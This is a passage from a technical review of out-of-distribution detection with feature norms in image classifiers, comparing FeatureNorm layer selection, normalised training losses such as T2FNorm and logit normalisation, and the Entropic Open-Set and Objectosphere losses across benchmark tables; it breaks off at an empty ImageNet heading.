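The table gives average FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. WRN28 is a ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. ODIN is a version of MSP that softens the softmax and slightly alters the input.

| Training data and network | Chosen block | FeatureNorm | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One before the last | 25.7% | 29.1% (ODIN) |
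| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | One before the last | 13.5% | 28.7% (energy) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Two before the last | 39.3% | 46.5% (energy) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | One before the last | 35.5% | 31.4% (energy with ReAct) |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Last | 27.6% | 53.5% (energy) |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | Last | 35.6% | 49.4% (ODIN) |

The paper's headline reductions in FPR95, 52.77% for WRN28 and 48.53% for VGG16, are relative. In absolute terms, FPR95 fell by 15.1 percentage points from the energy score's 28.65% for WRN28, and by 26.0 points for VGG16.

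FeatureNorm had the lowest average FPR95 in five of the six networks, but avoiding the last block explains only part of this. In VGG16 and MobileNetV3, the selection procedure chose the last block, so the improvement must have another cause. The competing methods' results also varied a lot across networks. Energy with ReAct was best on ResNet-50, but its FPR95 on VGG16 was 98.9%, worse than accepting images at random. In VGG11, FeatureNorm had a better FPR95 than the energy score but a slightly lower AUROC (91.2% against 91.7%).

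### Plain images and busy images

Results for CIFAR-10 differ greatly between unfamiliar datasets, which the averages don't show. LSUN is a collection of scene images, shrunk here to the size of CIFAR-10 images. All figures are FPR95.

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-18, energy | ResNet-18, FeatureNorm | WRN28, energy | WRN28, FeatureNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 30.5% | 7.1% | 33.1% | 3.8% |
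| Textures | 45.8% | 31.2% | 46.1% | 14.2% |
| Resized LSUN | 23.6% | 27.1% | 22.7% | 8.1% |
| Places365 | 43.7% | 62.5% | 39.1% | 48.7% |

Yu and colleagues explain this pattern by image complexity. Early blocks respond to edges and other small details. House numbers contain few of these, so their norms stay low until the last block, where they rise. The resized scenes are full of detail, and their norms start higher than those of the familiar images but drop in later blocks, which respond to larger patterns that the scenes lack. The jigsaws' norms change similarly, so the selection procedure favors a block where the norms of detailed images without a familiar object have dropped.

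A deeper network has more blocks where this drop can happen. On resized LSUN, FeatureNorm's FPR95 was 71.2% in VGG11, 27.1% in ResNet-18 and 8.1% in WRN28. These networks also differ in width and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth.

Places365 images are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, so only their content can distinguish them. On Places365, FeatureNorm had a worse FPR95 than the energy score in all three CIFAR-10 networks, but in WRN28 its AUROC was higher (90.9% against 88.5%). This can happen when a minority of familiar images have very low norms, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images must then also be low. Yu and colleagues did find that low-quality familiar images had low norms.

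On ImageNet, some supposedly unfamiliar images with high norms contained ImageNet classes, such as king penguins and honeycombs. These cases are errors in the test data more than failures of the norm.

### The order of layers inside a block

Yu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to the position of batch normalisation. In these networks, batch normalisation follows each convolution. It subtracts a channel's average on familiar images and divides by the channel's standard deviation on those images. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an unusual activation of 4 becomes 6. The skip connection then adds such values to the block's input, which can give unfamiliar images a large norm.

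WRN28 puts batch normalisation and ReLU before the convolution. The block's last operation is then a set of filters trained on familiar images, and the team expects these to respond weakly to unfamiliar ones. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 with WRN28's order:

| Unfamiliar images | Convolution first | Batch normalisation first |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Textures | 31.2% | 36.9% |
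| Cropped LSUN | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Resized LSUN | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 26.0% | 14.6% |
| Places365 | 62.5% | 49.3% |
| Average FPR95 | 25.7% | 21.0% |

The new order helped most with the three datasets on which FeatureNorm had been weak, although textures became harder to detect. The experiment supports the explanation for ResNet-18, but the explanation remains a conjecture for ResNet-50, which the team did not retrain with the new order.

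### Putting the chosen norm into other scores

Yu and colleagues also replace the last block's norm with the chosen block's norm in the formula for the logits. Suppose the class weights have length 1 and two images both have a last-block norm of 10 and a top cosine of 0.9, so both have a maximum logit of 9. If their norms in the chosen block are 6 and 2, their new maximum logits are 5.4 and 1.8, and the first image now looks more familiar than the second.

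| Network (CIFAR-10) | Energy score | Energy score with the chosen norm | FeatureNorm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.7% | 17.6% | 25.7% |
| WRN28 | 28.7% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| VGG11 | 46.5% | 35.4% | 39.3% |

The replacement lowered the energy score's FPR95 in all three networks. In ResNet-18 and VGG11, the combination also beat FeatureNorm alone, so the direction of the last features still held useful information. In WRN28, the combination was much worse than FeatureNorm alone. Some of the gain could come from a change of scale, because if the chosen norms are smaller overall, they would soften the softmax as a higher temperature does.

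### Why another team preferred the last layer

Park and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but they found that detection improved with depth and was best in the last hidden layer. Activation entropy also grew more during training in the deeper layers. The pattern held with and without class labels.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Park and colleagues plotted layers 5, 9, 13 and 17. In the usual numbering, these are the ends of ResNet-18's four stages, and the block that Yu and colleagues chose ends at layer 15, which was not plotted. Layer 17 could therefore work better than layer 13, and layer 15 better than both. Yu and colleagues' own procedure also selected the last block in two of six networks, so they do not hold that it is always a bad choice.

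They also measured different quantities. In a standard ResNet-18, the last hidden layer averages each channel of the last block over all positions, and Park and colleagues sum these averages to get the L1 norm. FeatureNorm takes an L2 norm over the positions, so it gives more weight to sharp peaks. In a 4 by 4 channel, a single value of 16 and sixteen values of 1 have the same average, but their L2 norms are 16 and 4. If unfamiliar images cause a few sharp peaks in the last block, FeatureNorm would look much worse there than the pooled L1 norm. Computing both formulas on the same blocks of the same network would test this directly, and would also rule out differences in training like those that may have affected GradNorm.

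The two papers share two unfamiliar datasets. On the house numbers, AUROC was 98.7% for FeatureNorm at the chosen block and 99.7% for NAN at the last hidden layer. On the Places scenes, FeatureNorm scored 84.6% and NAN 94.2%, even though MSP scored about 88.5% in both papers' networks. NAN also counts active units, so its lead may not come from the layer. But the result suggests that moving to an earlier block can make the norm somewhat worse at detecting new content while making it better at detecting unusually plain images.

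### No single best layer

A wider search confirms that the best depth depends on the network and the kind of shift. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer. The largest activations dominate this score, so, like a norm, it measures how strongly a layer responds. They then used the test labels to find the best hidden layer, so its score is an upper limit rather than the performance of a usable detector. The table shows AUROC for networks trained on ImageNet.

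| Network | Final logits, near / far | Best hidden layer, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% / 89.5% | 79.0% / 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 65.2% / 81.7% | 85.2% / 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.9% / 78.7% | 74.1% / 88.4% |

The logits sometimes did better than the best hidden layer. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the logits reached 90.9% on far shifts, compared with 76.1% for the best hidden layer. The best layers for detecting new classes tended to be late in the network. Early layers were good at detecting noise, blur and other damage to CIFAR-10 images.

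Some of the best layers responded *more* strongly to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Guglielmo and Masana reported the AUROC for whichever direction was correct, but anyone using a detector in practice must know the direction in advance. NormRatio avoids this problem by searching only for blocks that respond more strongly to intact training images.

Guglielmo and Masana tried three ways of combining all the layers instead of choosing one, but none beat the logits on average. One treated the layer energies as a vector and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the training data. This raised AUROC from 91.8% to 94.3% on house numbers but lowered it from 89.3% to 63.7% on Places365.

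### Combining a few layers

More selective combinations have done better, at least in some models. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP and six other kinds of vision model. The final layer was usually the best single layer, but averaging the scores of three to six layers helped CLIP considerably. Supervised vision transformers hardly benefited, because their earlier layers gave nearly uniform class probabilities.

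In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the team's combination of layer scores lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet from 42.3% to 30.7%. FPR95 fell most on textures, from 57.3% to 25.5%, but rose on one set of scenes, from 37.4% to 45.6%. The team chose the layers whose combined scores on familiar images were most concentrated. Randomly chosen layers did about as well on average, but their results varied much more.

A single set of layers may not suit every image. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) trained a small network on some familiar images and web photographs of other things to choose a set for each image. This cut average FPR95 to 18.9%, from about 33.5% for the best fixed set from the same pool. The useful layers also differed between two versions of CLIP: they were often early and middle layers in one, especially for textures, and more often late layers in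 the other.

For medical images, *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) also reports that the useful depth changes with the type of scan. *CLASP* (2026), which covers tissue slides, chest X-rays and brain scans, ranks layers by how much new information each one adds and sets the number to keep automatically.

Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, use only familiar images to choose a layer, looking for the point where features suddenly start to vary in fewer directions. For each layer, they calculate the entropy of the variance across directions and divide it by the number of features. With four directions, the result is 0.35 if all vary equally and 0.04 if one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each. They choose the layer where this value drops most from the previous layer, join its features to those of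 the penultimate layer, and measure a single Mahalanobis distance.

In a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as the familiar data, this lowered average FPR95 to 36.0%, from 46.9% for *Mahalanobis++* on the penultimate layer alone. The penultimate layer remained important, since a version that could leave it out did worse. Adding a third layer also reduced performance.

These results are only indirect evidence about where to measure the norm, because the detectors discard it. *MM++* scales each layer's features to length 1, as does *Prototype Fusion* (2026), which averages similarities over several layers of a convolutional network. The CLIP methods use cosines, which don't depend on length. These detectors show which layers contain useful directions, but the norm could be most useful at a different layer.

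### Before or after the final LayerNorm

*GEODE* (2026) points out that vision transformers usually apply layer normalisation just before the classifier, which gives all feature vectors nearly the same L2 norm. Without its learned scaling factors, this step would give every 768-feature vector in ViT-B/16 a norm of √768, or about 27.7. *GEODE* therefore measures the norm before this step, on the vector that summarises the image.

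The L1 norm can still vary after this step, because it depends on how evenly the activity is spread. That may be why adding the L1 norm to Liu and Qin's detector helped slightly in ViT-B/16. It helped more in Swin v2, which averages over image patches after the final normalisation, so even its L2 norms can differ. *Mahalanobis++* found that the norms in such a network varied widely between and within classes.

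Each transformer block also has several points where features can be taken. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from different points inside pretrained vision transformers. Activations inside the feedforward part of a block worked best when the new images differed greatly from the pretraining data, while the normalised output of the attention part was better when the differences were small. They classified the new images rather than rejecting them, but a similar comparison for norms would have to specify the point within the block as well as the block's depth.

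## Does normalising features during training make the norm more informative?

The final LayerNorm in a vision transformer removes most differences in length just before the classifier. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) adds a similar step to other networks. During training, the method divides each feature vector h by its length and passes h/‖h‖ to the classifier, so the loss depends only on the direction of h. At test time, it uses the undivided length as the familiarity score. The change takes two lines of code. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), also normalised features, but its detector discarded the length.

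### Why cross-entropy favours equal norms

The argument starts from the equal lengths of collapsed features. If no feature vector may be longer than ρ, the cross-entropy loss for K classes cannot fall below

log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−ρ √K ‖W‖ / (K − 1)))

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared class weights. The loss reaches this minimum only if every vector has length ρ and the class directions form a simplex. In the earlier example with three class weights of length 1, the minimum for ρ = 2 is the familiar 0.095.

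Equal norms are best because lengthening a vector brings diminishing returns. Two vectors that point at the correct class with norms of 2 and 4 have an average loss of 0.050, compared with 0.022 if both had a norm of 3. Once the network normalises its features, both arrangements have the same loss, so the loss no longer pushes the norms to be equal.

Haas and colleagues also hypothesise that an ordinary network learns to give every input, familiar or not, a similar norm. Their measurements suggest this, though collapse doesn't imply it. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without normalisation gave roughly the same average norm to CIFAR-10 test images, house numbers, scrambled images and random noise. With normalisation, the norms of familiar images were much larger on average, and more varied.

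One of their own comparisons counts against collapse as the main cause. They note that much more collapse occurs between 60 and 350 epochs, which should make an ordinary network's norm less useful. But the norm's AUROC rose from 65.6% to 77.8% on house numbers and from 77.1% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy also rose, which may have hidden some loss of information.

### A step at right angles

After normalisation, changing the length of the feature vector h does not change the classifier's loss. Each gradient step is therefore at right angles to h and makes it longer, as in SimCLR. Face recognition researchers had noticed this growth earlier and treated it as a side effect to suppress.

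Suppose a vector of length 2 lies midway between classes 1 and 2 in the three-class example but belongs to class 1. The gradient has length 0.43, so a step with a learning rate of 1 turns the vector 12 degrees towards class 1 and lengthens it to 2.05. If the vector starts at length 10, the step turns it by only half a degree and lengthens it to 10.0004. Similarly, Draganov and colleagues prove that the most one step can improve a cosine loss shrinks with the square of the vector's length.

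### Does the length record familiarity?

This geometry alone makes a vector's length depend on how much the vector has turned, which is not the same as how familiar the image is. A vector that already points the right way gets almost no gradient, while the vector for a difficult image could keep turning and grow a lot. An unfamiliar image gets no gradient of its own, so its norm depends entirely on weights fitted to other images.

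Haas and colleagues fill this gap with the theory of coherent gradients, which holds that weight updates are strongest when many training images produce gradients in the same direction. Features common to many images would then be reinforced most, and an image with many of these features would have a long feature vector. They say this link is not guaranteed for every model or dataset, and they leave the causal analysis to future work.

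To test the idea, they sorted CIFAR-10 images into four groups by final norm and added up how far each group's features had moved from epoch to epoch. The longest vectors had moved the most, partly because a vector cannot grow to length 40 without moving far, and turning through a given angle moves a long vector farther than a short one. In the network without normalisation, the four groups had moved by similar amounts, but their norms also covered a much narrower range.

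Accuracy is a better test. When the team sorted test images into 125 groups by norm, accuracy rose almost steadily with the norm in the normalised network and more erratically in the ordinary one. The norm was also closely related to softmax confidence (MSP), which rose almost linearly with the norm after the team scaled the long features down to stop softmax from saturating. With this scaling, MSP detected CIFAR-100 images as well as the norm did (both 88.7%) and house numbers nearly as well (96.8% against 97.4%), although the scaling factor had been tuned on test data. Normalised training may therefore improve the network's confidence in general, with the norm as a convenient measure of it.

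### Detection with the norm alone

Each cell below gives two results, first without normalisation and then with it, using the norm as the only score. The near dataset is CIFAR-100, except for the network trained on CIFAR-100, where it is CIFAR-10. The epochs listed are for the normalised network.

| Network and training data | Epochs | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, near dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
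| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 60 | 77.8% / 97.4% | 81.0% / 88.7% | 93.7% / 92.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 350 | 77.8% / 96.0% | 81.0% / 89.7% | 93.7% / 93.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.8% / 98.6% | 77.7% / 90.4% | 93.8% / 94.1% |
| Compact transformer, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 62.2% / 92.0% | 70.9% / 89.7% | 96.4% / 96.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 150 | 83.0% / 91.1% | 73.2% / 77.1% | 74.2% / 74.7% |
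| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 60 | 65.7% / 85.4% | 63.5% / 62.0% | 46.5% / 39.9% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 60 | 68.5% / 85.9% | 66.2% / 64.8% | 52.5% / 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the gains are large. The normalised ResNets in the first three rows did better after 60 or 100 epochs of training than the ordinary ones did after 350. But the ordinary ResNet-18 is a weak baseline, since the plain L1 norm did much better in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Results also varied between training runs, with FPR95 on house numbers ranging from 6.9% to 23.5% over 15 runs of the 60-epoch network.

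The TinyImageNet results are much less encouraging. Normalisation still improved detection of house numbers, but it slightly worsened detection of CIFAR-100 images and lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 6.6 points. Both versions were poor classifiers after 60 epochs, so longer training might change these results.

### T2FNorm and the vectors that shrank

*T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) independently proposed almost the same method. It also multiplies the normalised vector by 1/τ, with τ = 0.1, so the classifier always receives a vector of length 10 during training. This factor makes high confidence easier to reach. In the three-class example, a perfectly aligned vector gives the correct class a probability of only 0.69 at length 1, but almost 1 at length 10.

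The network normalises features when it classifies an image but not when it scores the image's familiarity. For scoring, it multiplies the raw vector by 10 and applies an ordinary detector such as MSP. Regmi and colleagues reason that normalising during scoring would make unfamiliar inputs look familiar by giving them the same length as familiar ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it raised average FPR95 from 19.7% to 48.7%.

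The average norms in that network, before any scaling, changed in an unexpected way:

| Training | Familiar norm | Unfamiliar norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| Logit normalisation | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

The difference between the two averages hardly changed, from 0.73 under cross-entropy to 0.75 under T2FNorm. The ratio rose because both kinds of vector shrank, and the unfamiliar ones shrank proportionally much more. In the three-class example, suppose vectors with these T2FNorm averages both point at class 1. Multiplying them by 10 gives lengths of 9 and 1.5, and MSPs of 0.999997 and 0.83. The two vectors would be identical if they were normalised.

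A simple growth account does not easily explain these numbers. Many of the CIFAR-10 vectors in Haas and colleagues' network grew longer than 20, while the average familiar vector in Regmi and colleagues' network ended up shorter than 1, yet the norm was informative in both. Weight decay plausibly caused the shrinkage, because shortening a vector does not raise the loss when the loss ignores its length. Draganov and colleagues likewise saw norms fall gradually in SimCLR and SimSiam when they chose a suitable weight decay. Detection depends on familiar vectors keeping more of their length than unfamiliar ones, whether or not they grow.

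### Logit normalisation

Both methods followed *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which normalises the vector of logits, f, instead of the features. Its loss is cross-entropy computed on f/(τ‖f‖), with τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10. In a WRN-40-2 trained on CIFAR-10, this loss cut the average FPR95 of MSP from 49.5% to 15.7%. GradNorm improved even more, with its AUROC rising from 72.3% to 96.3%.

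Shortening the logit vectors is not enough to improve detection. Wei and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on the logit norm, which shortened the vectors to almost the same length for familiar and unfamiliar images (1.90 and 1.74), and FPR95 rose to 57.6%. With normalisation, the lengths were 1.48 and 0.49.

### Distance to the boundaries instead of the origin

Ding and colleagues found that logit normalisation squeezes the features into a few dominant directions, which they call dimensional collapse. They also describe an "origin collapse", in which the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near the origin. Norm-based detectors rely on this, but Ding and colleagues regard it as a defect that limits other detectors. They argue that logit normalisation encourages origin collapse because the loss divides by the logit norm, which is roughly proportional to the feature's distance from the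 origin.

Dividing by that distance does not by itself shorten feature vectors. Without biases, shortening a feature vector leaves the normalised logits, and so the loss, unchanged. The short vectors that Regmi and colleagues measured therefore need another explanation, such as weight decay.

The proposed replacement, Extended Logit Normalization, divides the logits by the average distance from h to the boundaries between the predicted class c and each of the other classes:

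D(h) = [1/(K − 1)] Σ |(w_c − w_j) · h + b_c − b_j| / ‖w_c − w_j‖

The sum runs over every class j except c. Three vectors from the earlier example, all of norm 10, have very different values of D:

| Direction of the vector | Distances to the two boundaries | D |
|---|---|---|
| Towards class 1 | 8.66 and 8.66 | 8.66 |
| Midway between classes 1 and 2 | 0 and 8.66 | 4.33 |
| At right angles to all class weights | 0 and 0 | 0 |

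In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, D is zero throughout a 503-dimensional region, whereas the norm is zero only at the origin. Ding and colleagues credit this larger region with preventing collapse. But without biases, D doubles when h doubles, so the new loss, like the old one, doesn't depend on the length of h. Its advantage must come from how it treats directions. They did measure features spreading over more directions, so the dimensional collapse eased even if their explanation is incomplete. The new loss also needs no temperature. Doubling all the class weights and biases doubles the logits but not D, so the network can learn its own scale.

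### Accuracy and ImageNet

The table compares the three losses with MSP as the score. Each cell gives AUROC on near and then far shifts.

| Training data | Cross-entropy | Logit normalisation | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 92.3% / 96.7% | 92.9% / 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 78.5% / 81.5% | 79.7% / 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 82.7% / 93.0% | 83.1% / 93.6% |
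| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% / 85.2% | 74.6% / 91.5% | 76.9% / 93.2% |

The gains on far shifts hold at ImageNet scale, where the extended version cut FPR95 from 51.5% to 27.7%. On near shifts, FPR95 fell only from 65.7% to 64.5%, and AUROC on SSB-hard, the harder of the two near datasets, fell from 72.1% to 70.5%. Other detectors could lose more. On ImageNet-200, the extended loss lowered Scale's AUROC from 84.8% to 80.8% on near shifts, but raised it from 94.0% to 95.2% on far shifts. The ImageNet-1K comparison may also slightly overstate the new loss's benefit. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned their network for 30 epochs, while their cross-entropy figures match OpenOOD's results for its standard network, which apparently did not have this extra training.

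Normalising during training usually lowers accuracy only slightly. After 200 epochs, logit normalisation lowered it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on ImageNet-200. The extended version lowered it by 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and raised it by 0.5 on ImageNet-200. In all six of its CIFAR comparisons, T2FNorm was either more accurate than cross-entropy or within about 0.6 points of it. The large losses on TinyImageNet are the main exception.

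None of the six detectors that Ding and colleagues used scores inputs by the feature norm alone, and Regmi and colleagues trained only on the two CIFAR datasets. The evidence that normalised training makes the norm more informative therefore comes from small images. In the largest such test, on TinyImageNet's 200 classes, normalised training brought an improvement only for house numbers.

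## Can a network be trained to send unknown inputs to the origin?

The normalisation methods train only on familiar images. Dhamija and colleagues also trained on known unknowns, and designed two losses to exaggerate the norm gap they had seen between digits and unknown characters. Researchers usually used such examples by adding a background class, an extra output for everything the network should reject. This forces very different images into one region of feature space. In a two-feature network with a background class, most unknown characters landed in that region, but many others lay among the digits, far from the origin, and received high probabilities.

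### The Entropic Open-Set loss

The first loss has no extra output. For an image with softmax probabilities p₁, …, p_K over the K known classes, it is

J_E = −log p_c, if the image belongs to known class c

J_E = −(1/K) Σⱼ log p_j, if the image is a known unknown

The first line is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is cross-entropy against an even split over the classes, and it is lowest when the probabilities are equal. This is because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The probabilities average 1/K, so the loss is at least log K, and it reaches this value only if they are all equal. Without biases, a zero feature vector gives equal probabilities, so it minimises the second loss.

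Any vector at right angles to all the class weights produces the same logits as the zero vector. The ResNet-18 in the experiments had 1,024 features, enough for many nonzero vectors to meet this condition. In a network with only two features, normally only the zero vector does.

Dhamija and colleagues object that long vectors of this kind are unstable. In the earlier three-class example, if the vector of norm 10 at right angles to the class weights tilts 10 degrees towards class 1, that class's probability rises from one third to 0.87. With a vector of norm 0.5, the same tilt raises it only to 0.36.

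### The Objectosphere loss

The second loss adds a penalty on the norm itself:

J_R = J_E + λ max(ξ − ‖h‖, 0)², for a known image

J_R = J_E + λ‖h‖², for a known unknown

The radius ξ is the smallest norm at which a known image incurs no penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For known unknowns, the total loss now has its only minimum at the origin, because J_E reaches its lowest value, log K, there, and λ‖h‖² is zero there and positive everywhere else.

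The table works this out for the three-class example, with ξ = 10 and λ = 0.01.

| Image | Feature vector | J_E | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, class 1 | Norm 2, towards class 1 | 0.095 | 0.01 × (10 − 2)² = 0.64 | 0.735 |
| Known, class 1 | Norm 10, towards class 1 | 0.0000006 | 0 | 0.0000006 |
| Known unknown | Norm 2, towards class 1 | 2.095 | 0.01 × 2² = 0.04 | 2.135 |
| Known unknown | Norm 10, at right angles to all weights | 1.099 | 0.01 × 10² = 1.00 | 2.099 |
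| Known unknown | Norm 0 | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |

The Entropic loss doesn't distinguish between the last two rows, but the penalty does.

This method adds two settings to tune. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the known-unknown classes and testing candidate values on the other half. A larger ξ tends to lengthen all the features, including those of unknown inputs, so it does not guarantee better separation. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) points out that pushing all unknown inputs towards zero makes it hard to tell one unknown class from another, which is a drawback for systems that must later learn new classes.

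### Measured norms

In the first experiments, the team trained LeNet++, a small convolutional network with two features, on handwritten digits, using Latin letters as the known unknowns. They then measured feature norms for new digits and for characters from classes absent in training. The first two numeric columns give means and standard deviations.

| Training | Norm, digits | Norm, unknown characters | Ratio of means | Difference in standard deviations |
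|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 94.90 ± 27.47 | 32.27 ± 18.47 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Entropic | 50.14 ± 17.36 | 1.50 ± 2.50 | 33.4 | 3.9 |
| Objectosphere | 76.80 ± 28.55 | 2.19 ± 4.73 | 35.1 | 3.6 |

Both losses sent most unknown characters close to the origin, even though these came from classes not used in training with either loss. Dhamija and colleagues state that the Objectosphere loss gave the greatest separation, which is true of the difference between the means (74.6 against 48.6 for the Entropic loss) and, barely, of their ratio. But the norms also varied more under the Objectosphere loss. Relative to the pooled standard deviation (last column), the Entropic loss separated the groups slightly better.

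The two losses also gave similar softmax outputs on unknown characters, with an average entropy of 1.98 for the Entropic loss and 2.03 for the Objectosphere loss. An even split over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30. The losses should behave alike in this network because, with two features, both normally have their only minimum at the origin.

### The open-set classification rate

AUROC gives a known image credit for a high score even if the network assigns it to the wrong class. Dhamija and colleagues therefore introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which plots two quantities as the threshold θ varies:

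- the correct classification rate (CCR), the share of known images that the network assigns to the right class with a probability above θ
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unknown images that receive a probability of at least θ for any known class

Suppose a threshold accepts 10 of 1,000 unknown images and 850 of 1,000 known ones, and the network classifies 820 of those 850 correctly. The curve then passes through an FPR of 1% and a CCR of 82%. At the lowest threshold, the CCR equals closed-set accuracy.

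The next table gives the CCR at an FPR of 1%. The ResNet-18 learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as known unknowns and the other half held back for testing. In the last column, the score is the softmax probability times the feature norm.

| Network | Unknown test images | Plain softmax | Background class | Entropic | Objectosphere | Objectosphere × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
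| LeNet++ | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% | No gain |
| LeNet++ | NotMNIST characters | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% | No gain |
| LeNet++ | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% | No gain |
| ResNet-18 | House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Held-back CIFAR-100 classes | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |

On the character datasets, both losses did far better than plain softmax, but the Objectosphere loss improved little on the Entropic loss. On photographs, the Entropic loss did better than the Objectosphere loss at every reported false positive rate. In LeNet++ generally, it matched or beat the Objectosphere loss with some random starting weights.

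With ResNet-18, the Entropic loss did worse on house numbers than plain softmax at all four FPRs the team reported. On the same test, the background class beat the unscaled Objectosphere loss at FPRs of 0.01% and 10%. Many long vectors satisfy the Entropic loss in 1,024 dimensions, which may explain its poor result, but this is a guess because the team gave average norms only for LeNet++.

Multiplying by the norm brought the clearest gain in the larger network, raising the CCR on held-back classes by more than seven points. As with GradNorm, the norm can still rank long vectors after softmax has saturated. Dhamija and colleagues did not report this product for the other three kinds of training, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the Objectosphere loss.

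### Letters protect against photographs, but not the reverse

What the network learns to reject depends heavily on the choice of known unknowns. The digit network trained with letters also learned to reject CIFAR photographs, but when trained with CIFAR photographs it did not learn to reject letters.

Letters share strokes and curves with digits, so a network must learn finer differences to give them short vectors. Photographs lack most of the features of digits, which may be why even plain softmax handled them well. They are also easy to tell from digits, so a network can satisfy the loss on them without learning anything about the shapes of characters. Dhamija and colleagues compare this to the known importance of hard negatives, the examples a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

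### Chemicals and faces

*Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues, 2021) reports favourable results in identifying substances from the way they scatter laser light. The network had to recognise 20 amino acids. Ten other chemicals served as known unknowns, and ten more appeared only in testing. With simpler methods, a probability cutoff of 0.99 let through 10% of the unknown spectra and left 7% of the amino acid spectra unanswered. With the Entropic loss, a cutoff of 0.93 produced no false positives and left 2.37% unanswered. With the Objectosphere loss, a cutoff of 0.91 also produced no false positives and left only 0.26% unanswered.

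The conditions were easy because the training and test spectra came from the same set of measurements of pure crystalline samples, and a closed-set network distinguished all 40 chemicals with at least 97% accuracy in each of five runs.

Faces were harder. In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) studied watchlists, where a system must identify a few enrolled people and ignore everyone else. They left large face recognition networks unchanged and trained a small adapter network on the features those networks produced. Their Maximal Entropy loss differs from the Entropic loss only in subtracting a margin of 0.4 from the correct logit of each known face, so that logit must exceed the others by more to reach the same loss.

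The table gives the share of enrolled faces that the system identified correctly when its threshold accepted 1% of unknown faces. VGGFace2 and ArcFace are the underlying networks. UCCS contains surveillance photographs of students. For IJB-C, a collection of stills and video frames, the known unknowns came from another dataset, LFW.

| Dataset and network | No adapter | Plain softmax | Entropic | Objectosphere | Maximal Entropy |
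|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCS, VGGFace2 | 44.9% | 54.7% | 57.2% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| UCCS, ArcFace | 70.1% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| IJB-C, VGGFace2 | 32.2% | 32.6% | 37.7% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| IJB-C, ArcFace | 77.2% | 44.9% | 69.2% | 54.0% | 70.6% |

The losses helped modestly on UCCS, where the known unknowns came from the same cameras. On IJB-C with ArcFace features, every adapter did worse than using no adapter, and the Objectosphere loss lowered performance by 23 points. Training on LFW faces, which are mostly sharp and frontal, did not push the norms of enrolled and unknown IJB-C faces apart. Image quality also affects the norm of a face.

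When Vareto and colleagues took the known unknowns from IJB-C, the norms separated better and networks trained with the losses outperformed the unadapted ones. But those known unknowns were the same people who served as unknown faces in the test. The team treats the result as an upper limit, since a real watchlist system would rarely have training photographs of the strangers it later processes. Their final score was a cosine similarity, which ignores the norm, so the Objectosphere loss could help identification only by changing the directions of the features.

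### ImageNet

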